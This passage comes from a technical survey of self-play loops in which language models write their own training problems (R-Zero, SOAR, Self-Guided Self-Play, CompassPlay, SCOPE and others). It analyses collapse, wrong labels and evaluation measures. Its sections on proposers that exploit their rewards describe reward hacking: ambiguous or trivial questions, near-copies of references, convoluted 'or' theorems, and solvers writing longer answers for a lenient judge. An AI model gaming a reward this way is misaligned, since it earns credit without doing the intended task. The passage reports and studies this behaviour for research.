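1 − 2|p − 1/2| − |C|/B,

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, B is the number of questions in the batch, and |C| is the number of questions in the same group of similar wording, including the question itself. The grouping relies on BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. A question in the wrong format earns zero.

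For illustration, take a batch of eight questions:

| Question | Matching answers | 1 − 2 × distance of p from 1/2 | Repetition penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with distinctive wording | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Three with nearly identical wording | 5 of 10 each | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.625 each |
| A hard one | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| An easy one | 9 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
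| A very easy one | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One in the wrong format | – | – | – | 0 |

The average reward is about 0.41. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely, so the proposer learns to write more questions like the first five, including the three near-copies. In a batch of 128, the size Huang and colleagues used, three near-copies would each lose only 3/128, or about 0.02. The penalty therefore matters only when questions with nearly the same wording make up much of a batch, and it doesn't take earlier batches into account.

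The formula also counts agreement as success. If half of the answers agree, the question may be at the edge of the solver's ability, or it may be so badly worded that the solver has to guess what it means. Both kinds of question earn the full reward and pass the filter.

The first round produced most of the improvement. According to the *R-Zero* project page, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights raised its average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three. A solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached 44.4, so training the proposer accounted for about two thirds of the first round's gain. The average for a model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds, compared with 51.9 when the solver practised on an untrained proposer's questions.

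Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on a standard set of mathematics problems with human-provided answers. This alone gave a score of 49.0, almost the same as three rounds of R-Zero without human answers. Training on the human data after two rounds of R-Zero raised the score to 51.3, but doing so after three rounds raised it only to 49.6. The third round therefore improved the model's own score but left it worse prepared for further training, although a single run could show this by chance. The larger model showed no such drop.

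### What happens in later rounds

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds. The average score of the model with 4 billion weights fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5, about where it had been before the first round. The 8-billion-weight model fell from 54.7 to 53.1. Huang and colleagues had already seen a decline at every size they tested, and it came sooner in smaller models. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round.

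Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on the 4-billion-parameter model, and all six improved and then declined. With the simplest method, which did not select problems, accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. They date the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8. R-Zero improved for longer in these runs than in those of Li and colleagues, peaking at 48.7% in round 9 and ending at 44.3%. The amount of training in a round can differ between studies, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the round number. The marking was probably stricter too, because R-Zero scores 79% elsewhere in the paper on problems from the same collection.

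Wang and colleagues tested the model trained in the bare loop by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 problems. Between round 4 and round 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct approaches per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The model had settled on fewer ways of solving problems, many of them wrong. If it had only become less consistent, eight attempts would still have turned up most of the old solutions.

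### Wrong labels

The most obvious possible cause is the majority vote. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but five of the solver's ten answers are 12 and three are 15. The label is then 12, so training makes 12 more common and 15 rarer. The next vote on a similar question will favor the wrong answer even more.

The labels became less accurate over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each round and treated its answers as correct. By this standard, 79% of the labels were right in round 1, 69% in round 2 and 63% in round 3. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%, followed by 42% in round 4, when the model's score fell. Gemini's figures are considerably lower than GPT-4o's, but both sets decline steeply.

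Huang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that wrong labels were the main cause. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. There was no single level of label accuracy at which both models began to decline. But a small model may tolerate fewer errors than a large one, so this comparison does not rule out wrong labels as the main cause.

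A better test is to remove the errors and see whether the decline stops. Wang and colleagues report that the bare loop still lost 14 points when they marked it against known correct answers, more than any of the other five methods. This would mean that a collapse doesn't require wrong labels. It is unclear which system they ran, though, because their paper describes it as R-Zero in one place and as their own simplified loop in another.

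Wrong labels may still speed up a decline. When Huang and colleagues had one model play both roles, only 63% of its labels were correct in round 1 and 33% in round 3. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round, whereas the version with separate models improved for three rounds. They suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Sharing one set of weights also makes the two kinds of training interfere, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

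### Old skills in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the words in questions, so it treats a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits as different from one about the wheels of cars and bicycles, even though both need the same algebra. Li and colleagues tested whether this had allowed the proposer to repeat the same problems in different words.

Researchers had a second language model translate each of R-Zero's questions into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names such as x and y in place of chickens and cars. Another model turned each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs got similar lists. By this measure, the questions became more alike from round to round, even as the penalty for similar wording fell. GPT-4o also compared each new question with the three closest earlier questions. It judged 71% equivalent to an earlier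 question at first and 84% by the end.

Li and colleagues then changed the proposer's reward to discourage this repetition. Their system, R-Diverse, remembers the questions from all earlier rounds. Let m be a new question's similarity to the closest remembered one and a its average similarity to all of them. The extra penalty is

0.5 × (m − 0.5) + 0.5 × (a − 0.25),

where a bracket counts as zero if it is negative. A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 on the scale they use, so even a perfectly pitched question would lose half its value. The solver also spends 30% of its practice on questions from earlier rounds.

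With these changes, the 4-billion model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6, about 10 points above R-Zero at the same stage and 3.5 above R-Zero's best. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing both the memory of past questions and the practice on them lowered the final score to 49.6. Going back to comparing words instead of programs lowered it to 50.5. Dropping only the practice on old questions lowered it to 51.2, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem too.

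This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the outcome changed with it. However, it covers only five rounds. In the longer runs by Wang and colleagues, R-Diverse's greater diversity gave it a higher peak than R-Zero, 49.9% in round 8, but it had fallen to 45.5% by round 15, a loss about as large as R-Zero's.

Vocabulary dropout is a simpler way to discourage repetition. It blocks a changing, random part of the proposer's vocabulary, so the proposer can't rely on the same phrases. It needs no extra models to compare questions. But because it only blocks words, the proposer may still write the same problem with different ones, such as "cars" instead of "chickens".

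The solver's success rate did not signal any of this in advance. In R-Zero's first three rounds, each round's solver got 48%, 53% and 45% of the next set of questions right, judged against GPT-4o's answers. These rates are close to the 50% that a method based on success rates would aim for, yet the collapse came in the next round. A question can appear ideally difficult even when the solver has already practised the underlying skill hundreds of times, because careless errors also lower success rates.

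### Proposers that exploit their reward

A proposer can earn reward without teaching the solver anything. In R-Zero, an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers in half earns as much reward as a good one. Filtering can remove some of these questions. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter on the solver's training questions, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4, and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. They attribute the loss partly to ambiguous or badly posed questions, but the filter also removes questions that are too easy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss each kind caused.

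Absolute Zero's reward has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues report that its proposer tends to drift towards trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged. A problem the solver always gets right earns zero, but a proposal that fails the system's checks loses a full point. If ambitious programs often fail, a trivial one may be the safer choice. The proposer also sees earlier examples when it writes, and the first of these was itself a program that returns its input.

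Longer experiments provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues cite Luke Bailey and others, who in 2026 traced the plateau in long self-play runs to the proposer exploiting its reward. They also cite Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues, who found that the rule for admitting problems into training matters more for stability than the design of the reward. If that holds generally, checking each problem strictly may help more than refining the proposer's reward formula.

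### Nothing new to learn

Liu and colleagues trace all of these failures to one cause, which is that the loop keeps producing text without increasing the amount of structure the solver can still learn from it. They recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity, and having the system seek new information from outside.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, using epiplexity to measure learnable structure. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure, and induction tasks contained much more than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising. They describe the experiments as diagnostic and small. The results fit their explanation but don't show that a lack of structure caused the decline, since a solver failing for another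 reason might also have led to poorer tasks.

When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the solver, the measured structure, or epiplexity, first rose with size and then fell. They think the largest solvers memorised the data instead of finding patterns. But Finzi and colleagues showed with cellular automata that epiplexity can also fall when a model finds a simpler explanation, so the fall could instead be a sign of better learning.

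#### Can a closed loop create information?

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a self-training loop should stop improving the model. If the questions, answers and labels all come from the model, its new weights depend on the ability it is supposed to acquire only through its old weights. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, then implies that the new weights cannot contain more information about that ability than the old ones did.

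The theorem is correct, but it assumes unlimited computation, as does the claim that chess contains no more information than its rules. A real language model may contain facts and methods that it can't yet combine reliably, and practice can make them usable. The theorem also doesn't apply when something outside the model checks the answers. In Absolute Zero, each program run can give the model information it didn't have.

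The most direct way to add information is to include a little human-written material. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Wenhao Yu and colleagues introduced R-Few, in which the proposer is given a few human-written examples in every round and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated problems. A model with 8 billion weights scored 3 points higher in mathematics with R-Few than with R-Zero. It performed about as well as a model trained on 20 times as much human data. Other systems base the proposer's problems on outside texts or goals.

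### Measuring what each round adds

If loops fail because they stop producing anything new, it should be possible to detect this before the solver gets worse. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they take a small language model with 160 million weights and train it for one pass on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard it is for this small model to predict the next round's text:

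gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the previous round.

The loss is the average of −log₂(probability) over the tokens in each text. Suppose the small model's loss is 2.0 bits per token on the round it trained on and 2.3 on the next. The gain is the difference, 0.3 bits per token, so the new round contains something that the old one did not prepare the model for. If the loss on the new round is also 2.0 bits, the gain is zero.

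In the bare loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across all six methods, it fell below 10% of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. A similar drop came one round before the peak with a Llama model and on programming tasks.

#### Stopping early

The stopping rule ends training when the gain has been below the 10% threshold for two rounds in a row. The table compares it with ordinary validation, which stops when accuracy on a separate set of problems has not improved for two rounds and then goes back to the best version. The number in brackets is the round that produced the chosen version.

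| Loop | Best version | Stopped by gain | Stopped by validation | After round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 47.2% (7) | 48.1% (8) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 47.9% (8) | 48.6% (10) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 48.4% (7) | 49.6% (9) | 45.5% |
| Average of all six methods | 47.2% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 39.0% |

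Stopping by gain recovered most of what the long runs lost, and it doesn't require problems with known answers. But validation did slightly better on average, so anyone with a reliable test set can instead keep the version that scores highest on it.

Wang and colleagues also used the gain during training to give more weight to questions and answers that the small model predicted poorly. On seven mathematics tests, their loop averaged 50.2 without weighting or early stopping, 51.3 with weighting alone, 52.5 with early stopping alone and 53.6 with both. R-Diverse scored 52.6 in the same comparison. These scores are averages over five training runs with similar results, so the improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. Training the model on selected outside problems after the loop stopped raised its average by another 2.1 points.

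#### Novelty or noise?

The name "learnable information gain" promises more than the formula delivers. If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

divergence of the new round from the old + entropy of the new round − entropy of the old.

The divergence measures how far the new text's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Entropy measures how unpredictable each round's text is, whether or not there is any pattern behind it, so noise can raise the gain.

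Imagine that each round consists only of coin tosses, and that the bias of the coin changes between rounds:

| Old round | New round | Divergence | Change in entropy | Gain per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 50% heads | 0.74 bits | +0.53 bits | 1.27 bits |
| 50% heads | 90% heads | 0.53 bits | −0.53 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the new tosses are pure noise, but the gain is large. In the second row, a regularity has appeared that a learner could use, but the gain is zero because the fall in entropy exactly cancels the divergence. The gain therefore doesn't reliably show whether there is something to learn.

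Steady noise would do limited harm to the stopping rule. If the second and third rounds were both 50% heads, the gain would return to zero in the third. Noise that keeps changing, as on the channel-switching television set, would do more harm, because a proposer that wrote a different kind of nonsense every round could keep the gain high indefinitely. The weighting could make this worse, since it directs training towards whatever is hardest to predict.

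Wang and colleagues found that the stopping point hardly changed when they equalised the lengths of the texts or standardised their format. These controls rule out length and format as causes, but they do not show how the measure responds to noise. It worked as a warning in their runs, probably because the loops were becoming more repetitive rather than more random. The number of different solutions fell in the bare loop, which supports this explanation. The measure might give no warning in a loop that failed by drifting into nonsense.

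### Does a collapse mean that the loop is exhausted?

The solver's fall from 49.1 to 42.9 means that further training made it worse. If the loop had only run out of things to teach, the solver would have stayed where it was. Stopping R-Zero after round 3 would avoid the damage, but it would not show whether the solver could have learned more.

The evidence suggests that the model could have improved further. The same 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 when R-Diverse changed the proposer's reward, so R-Zero's method, rather than the model, had limited its peak. R-Diverse needed no outside problems, although it relied on two other models to recognise repetition. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, outside problems brought a further gain, which shows that their model could still improve after its own loop had stopped producing anything new.

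Model size had some effect on how long improvement lasted. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' argument that capacity must grow, but larger models also started with more accurate knowledge and more varied solutions, which could also explain the effect. Nearly all the long runs used models with 4 billion weights or fewer, far below the size of leading systems, so they provide little evidence of when a much larger model would peak.

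The runs were also short. Three rounds of R-Zero amount to 45 updates of the solver, and its collapse came within the next 15 or 30. It seems unlikely that a model could exhaust the mathematics it can write about in so few steps. A direct test would be to train a fresh copy of the model on the questions from a late round, with correct answers. If the copy improved, the questions would still be useful for training, and the fault would lie in the labels or in the state of the old solver. If it did not improve, the proposer would need repair.

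## Keeping self-written problems useful over long training runs

R-Zero and Absolute Zero rewarded the proposer for writing difficult problems, even if the solver learned nothing from them. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead use rewards that more closely track whether the problems help the solver improve, or give the proposer outside material to work from. One of these methods ran for 200 rounds, long enough for researchers to fit a curve to the solver's progress and estimate where it would level off.

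### Paying the proposer for measured improvement

The most direct remedy is to train the solver on the proposed problems and reward the proposer according to how much the solver improves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called SOAR, in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They took competition problems from two collections, MATH and HARP, and kept only those that Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, failed to solve in 128 attempts. They used half of these problems for training and half for testing.

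Failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model's success rate is zero. A model with a 0.5% success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 53% of the time. But successes that rare provide very little signal for reinforcement learning, and direct practice on the hard problems soon stopped helping.

In SOAR, the proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model. Each step of the proposer's training works as follows:

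1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions and answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, a copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten updates.
3. The copy attempts a sample of 64 hard training problems. The set's reward is the copy's accuracy minus the accuracy of the solver it started from. Several copies train on each set, and the system averages their results to reduce noise.
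4. The proposer trains to make high-reward questions more likely, and the solver goes back to its earlier weights.

The solver keeps an improvement only through promotion, which happens when the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01. The copy trained on the best set then becomes the new starting point, and later sets have to improve on it. The threshold is low, since 1% of 64 problems is about two thirds of a problem.

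#### Gains on problems the model had always failed

Sundaram and colleagues reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all problems. For a single problem with success rate p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@32 shows how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

Direct training on the hard MATH problems gave a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@32 of 9.6%. A fresh solver trained on both the hard problems and the questions that had led to promotions in SOAR reached a pass@1 of about 2% and a pass@32 of about 19%. On HARP, adding such questions doubled pass@1 and raised pass@32 by half.

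These ratios are large, but the numbers behind them are small. If all the hard MATH problems had been equally difficult, a pass@1 of 2% would have meant a pass@32 of 48%. The actual pass@32 was 19%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of the problems, and most went unsolved in 32 attempts.

Extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8 points to pass@32 on MATH, compared with 9.3 for SOAR's questions. But SOAR trained many copies of the solver at each of up to 200 steps, which probably took far more computation than the direct training.

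Adding the 6,750 human-written problems of the standard MATH training set to the hard problems helped the solver more than adding SOAR's questions did. SOAR's questions recovered about 75% of the gain from those human-written problems on MATH and 50% on HARP, so SOAR is most useful where no easier problems are available.

#### Comparison with a reward for difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues also trained a proposer by the same procedure but rewarded it for questions of moderate difficulty. Its questions helped solvers less on average, and the results were erratic. One of the three training runs produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the test sets.

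The difficulty reward also made the questions more alike. Out of 128 questions, the untrained proposer wrote an estimated 35 that were truly different, the proposers rewarded for improvement wrote 32 and 35, and those rewarded for difficulty wrote 11. The untrained proposer's questions sometimes helped a solver as much as SOAR's did, but less reliably, so training seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. Training did not make the proposer better at solving the hard problems itself.

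#### Questions with wrong answers

The proposer in SOAR writes its own answers, and nothing checks them. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the questions that had led to promotions. It judged 63% to be well posed but only 32.8% to have a fully correct answer. Questions from the proposer rewarded for difficulty had correct answers 55% of the time but helped less. Sundaram and colleagues concluded that for a stuck model, the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer.

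The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the two sets of questions also differed in variety. The researchers did not train a solver on the same questions with corrected answers, or on only the third that had correct answers, so the correct third may account for most of the gain.

The wrong answers may have done so little damage because the solver's weights don't change when all its attempts at a question fail, and they all fail if it never produces the wrong answer. A wrong answer does harm when the solver tends to make the same mistake, which is always the case when the label comes from a majority vote.

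SOAR shows that a model that has stopped improving can write problems that help it learn again, but not that it can keep improving over a long training run. All the experiments used the 3-billion-parameter model, the proposer's reward levelled off within 200 steps, and no run promoted the solver more than four times.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for much longer to see how many of a fixed set of hard problems it could eventually solve. The set contained 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Most were automatic translations of ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers had removed theorems that two existing provers often solved and those that a language model judged unprovable because of translation errors.

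Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role to the usual two. A guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be simpler.
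2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems on which at most half of its attempts succeeded.
4. The guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines this score with difficulty.

The guide itself never trains during the loop.

#### The proposer's reward

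If s is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a new theorem is

(1 − s) × guide score.

The first factor counts as zero if every attempt fails, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the whole score is zero. For illustration:

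| New theorem | Successes | 1 − s | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful and simple | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| From the same field, simple | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 3.75 |
| Related but very convoluted | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Directly useful, but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A reward based only on difficulty would have ranked the convoluted theorem first. In each round, the system rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 before the proposer trains on them.

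People contributed more than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced and changed the guide's instructions so that it would penalise the flaws they found. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from another language model so that it would format its scores correctly.

#### Two hundred rounds

Bailey and colleagues compared the loop with reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone. They tuned three algorithms for this baseline and kept the best. They tracked the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. That rate can never fall, so it could hide a collapse. But the share of targets that the solver proved within eight attempts in a single round also rose steadily, which rules out serious forgetting.

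After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per theorem. However, the larger model had not practised on these theorems, while the solver had tried the hardest ones about 1,600 times.

A better comparison uses the 1,346 targets that the baseline had failed to prove in 4 million attempts. The loop made progress on these from the start and had proved nearly 10% of them after 8 million attempts. This comparison still favours the loop somewhat, because the loop made twice as many attempts and the baseline's score on this group was zero by definition.

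#### The growth curve

To estimate where progress would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted the solve rate R after C attempts with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting solve rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the number of attempts at which the solver has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how abruptly the curve rises. If R₀ is 40%, A is 67%, M is 1 million and B is 1, the solve rate is 53.5% after 1 million attempts, 60.3% after 3 million and 64.3% after 9 million. The solver has made 90% of its possible gain after 9 million attempts, and reaching 99% takes 99 million.

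The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone. The baseline's ceiling was therefore about 60% if the 7% means percentage points, or about 63% if it means a relative increase. Self-Guided Self-Play's measured solve rate passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so the advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating both curves.

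Bailey and colleagues left the first 100,000 attempts out of the curve fit because the rapid early gains distorted it. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the remaining data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and dropping the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. These checks show how well one run's data determine its own curve, but not how much the ceiling would differ in a second run.

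#### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the method missing:

| Version | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer trains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than the baseline, worse than without the guide |
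| Without target theorems | No | No | Yes | No better than the baseline |

The most important result is in the last row, where the proposer worked without the targets. It still wrote plenty of theorems that the solver found hard but could sometimes prove, but practicing on them did not improve the solve rate. The version without the guide clearly beat the baseline, and it differs from this one mainly in that the proposer reads the targets. To be useful, then, a theorem needed both a suitable success rate and a connection to something the solver could not yet do.

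Without the guide, the new theorems degenerated late in the run. After about 4 million attempts, more than 80% of the new theorems joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement of the form "P or Q or R" is true if any one part is true, so the solver has to find a part it can prove. That search probably makes the theorem harder without requiring any new mathematics. The proposer wrote more theorems that the solver could train on than it did in the full method, but the solver proved fewer targets.

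The evidence that this degeneration lowered performance is weaker than the evidence that it happened. The full method was ahead throughout the run, but the two ceilings differ by only 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty of the fit. A longer run might have shown a larger loss, since the theorems had been degenerate for only part of this one.

A frozen proposer cannot learn to exploit its reward, but it also cannot adapt as the solver improves. As the solver mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer tended to write, fewer new theorems were useful for training, and training gradually became ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

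AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also relies on a fixed proposer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system can generate millions of variants of one hard problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and train on them before it solves the original. This raised the solve rate on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points over a 12-hour proof search, but it could take hundreds of processor-days per problem. A fixed proposer is probably less of a handicap here, because the training only has to last until the system solves one problem.

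The solver can also stall the loop. When it was trained with CISPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its attempts at a theorem soon became nearly identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the performance ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. In the full method, the solver trained only on correct proofs of theorems it usually failed to prove, and its attempts stayed varied enough for the proposer to keep earning reward.

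### Rewarding a useful direction of change

Measuring improvement as SOAR does requires training several solvers for every set of questions. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without that training. It relies on the same approximation as Ding and Ye's Relative Transfer, based on the dot product of two gradients. If g is the gradient on a new problem and r the gradient on reference problems with known solutions, the proposer's reward is

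g·r / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if practice on the new problem would move the weights in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops the proposer from getting a higher reward just by writing problems with large gradients.

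In one experiment, this reward replaced the difficulty reward in Absolute Zero's programming loop. The references were 32 mathematics problems with human solutions, which the proposer never saw. Average accuracy over three runs was 58.4% on programming tests, up from 56.9% with the difficulty reward, and 50.4% on mathematics tests, up from 47.7%. The mathematics scores with the new reward varied by about 3 points between runs, so that gain is less certain. Computing the gradients made each step take about a third longer, and at equal computing time the final advantage shrank to about 1 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

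The difficulty reward itself may not improve accuracy. In a single run where the proposer received no training of its own, mathematics accuracy was 48.0%, about the same as when the proposer was trained with that reward.

The same experiment included a version of SOAR, which used more computing time in 20 steps than *CompassPlay* used in 200 and ended with lower accuracy. This version ran only once and differed from the original in several ways, so the result is better evidence of how much computing time SOAR needs than of how well it works.

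#### A proposer that copied its reference

The gradient reward created a new loophole when the researchers applied it to Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. They showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and used the same theorem as the reference. Training on a copy moves the weights in almost the same direction as training on the original, so copies received high rewards. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies.

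The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor that shrinks as the new theorem shares more of its symbols with the old one. From round 60 on, fewer than 0.5% of the new theorems were near-copies. But a proposer trained only on the novelty factor did worse than one trained on difficulty.

With both factors, the solver had proved 2,031 targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Both figures describe the same gap, because a lead of a few theorems corresponds to a large saving in time when the growth curve is nearly flat. Each method ran only once, and a difference of 21 theorems could easily be due to chance.

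### Questions from outside documents

A proposer can also draw on text it did not write. In *SPICE* (2025), one model reads a web document, writes a question about it, and then tries to answer the question without seeing the document. The question and answer can contain facts the model didn't know, so the argument that a closed loop cannot add information no longer applies.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a summary or a plan. The proposer bases each task on a Wikipedia article, and the solver can search for information but doesn't receive the article. A frozen copy of the original model writes marking criteria from the article and grades the solver's response. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average mark is 0.5.

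After three rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on eight tests rose from 37.7 to 43.1. Training on about 9,000 human-collected prompts gave 41.5. When Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer after the first round, the score rose by only 0.8 points over the next two, compared with 3.4 when the proposer kept learning. The solver's average score on the frozen proposer's tasks rose to 0.71, so the tasks had become too easy. The frozen proposer failed in the same way as in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, even though it had a fresh supply of articles.

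The articles did not prevent the models from exploiting their rewards either. Without a check that each task was about its article, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks and the solver's score fell to 37.4 in the third round. Without a penalty for length, the solver wrote ever longer answers, which the judge tended to mark more generously, and its score fell to 32.8. Both scores are below the untrained model's. With both safeguards, the score was still rising after three rounds of 20 updates, which is too short a run to show how long the improvement would last.

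*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses documents in a larger system, in which models with up to 30 billion weights write entire interactive environments as programs. The proposer earns the difference between the solver's score with a hint and its score without one, so it earns nothing for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help. The largest model averaged 5.3 points more on eight tests than the best alternative with a fixed collection of environments. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that both the documents and a memory of earlier environments were critical to this result.

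### Starting from no data at all

By contrast, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no documents, human-written problems or pretrained models in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Their proposer and solver were small networks that started with random weights.

The proposer writes short programs in a language much like Brainfuck, a computer runs them, and the solver learns to predict each program's output one byte at a time. The language can express any computation, so its programs can produce any pattern that a computer can generate. One program might print 1, 3, 5, 7 and another 1, 3, 9, 27. Cowsik and colleagues hoped that a solver trained on such output would learn general habits of prediction, such as noticing repetition and nesting, that also apply to text, images and sound.

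#### A reward that noise cannot earn

They first considered paying the proposer for output that was hard to predict, but a program could then earn a high reward by printing random bytes. This is the noisy-TV problem again. Their solution was to compare each output with what the solver had recently been able to learn. If g is the solver's gradient on the output and d is the change in its weights over the second half of training so far, the reward is roughly

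|g·d|.

The full formula also rescales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does. Output the solver has mastered has almost no gradient, so it earns little reward. Random bytes have a gradient, but it should be unrelated to the direction of the solver's lasting progress. The highest rewards go to output that extends what the solver is already learning. Cowsik and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on a small scale, so this explanation came partly after the fact.

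#### Loss on natural data

Cowsik and colleagues tested the solver on web text, photographs, speech, music, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. As they increased the amount of computation C, the loss L on each kind of data fell predictably and fitted the curve

L = E + A·C^−α,

where E is a floor that the loss approaches. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above the floor. Published values for models that train on text itself are between 0.048 and 0.099. The larger value doesn't mean that self-play is the better way to learn to predict text. It describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, and Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher without natural data.

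The curve also combines results from different networks instead of following one through training. For each amount of computation, it shows the best result across all model sizes, training lengths and numbers of networks whose predictions were averaged. Part of the steady fall therefore comes from using larger models. The largest had fewer than 25 million weights, about a thousandth of the size of many current open models.

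The strongest evidence for the adaptive proposer is that random programs in the same language lowered the loss much more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no geometric or Fibonacci sequences. The trained proposer had written a geometric sequence by round 256 and a Fibonacci sequence by round 512. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that training on randomly generated data can help with real tasks, so the new result concerns the value of choosing what to generate.

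Hand-designed data did better than self-play data when its design suited the test. Networks trained on sequences from artificial grammars predicted text and code better than the self-play networks did, but they did much worse on images, music and speech.

#### Testing the problems on a fresh learner

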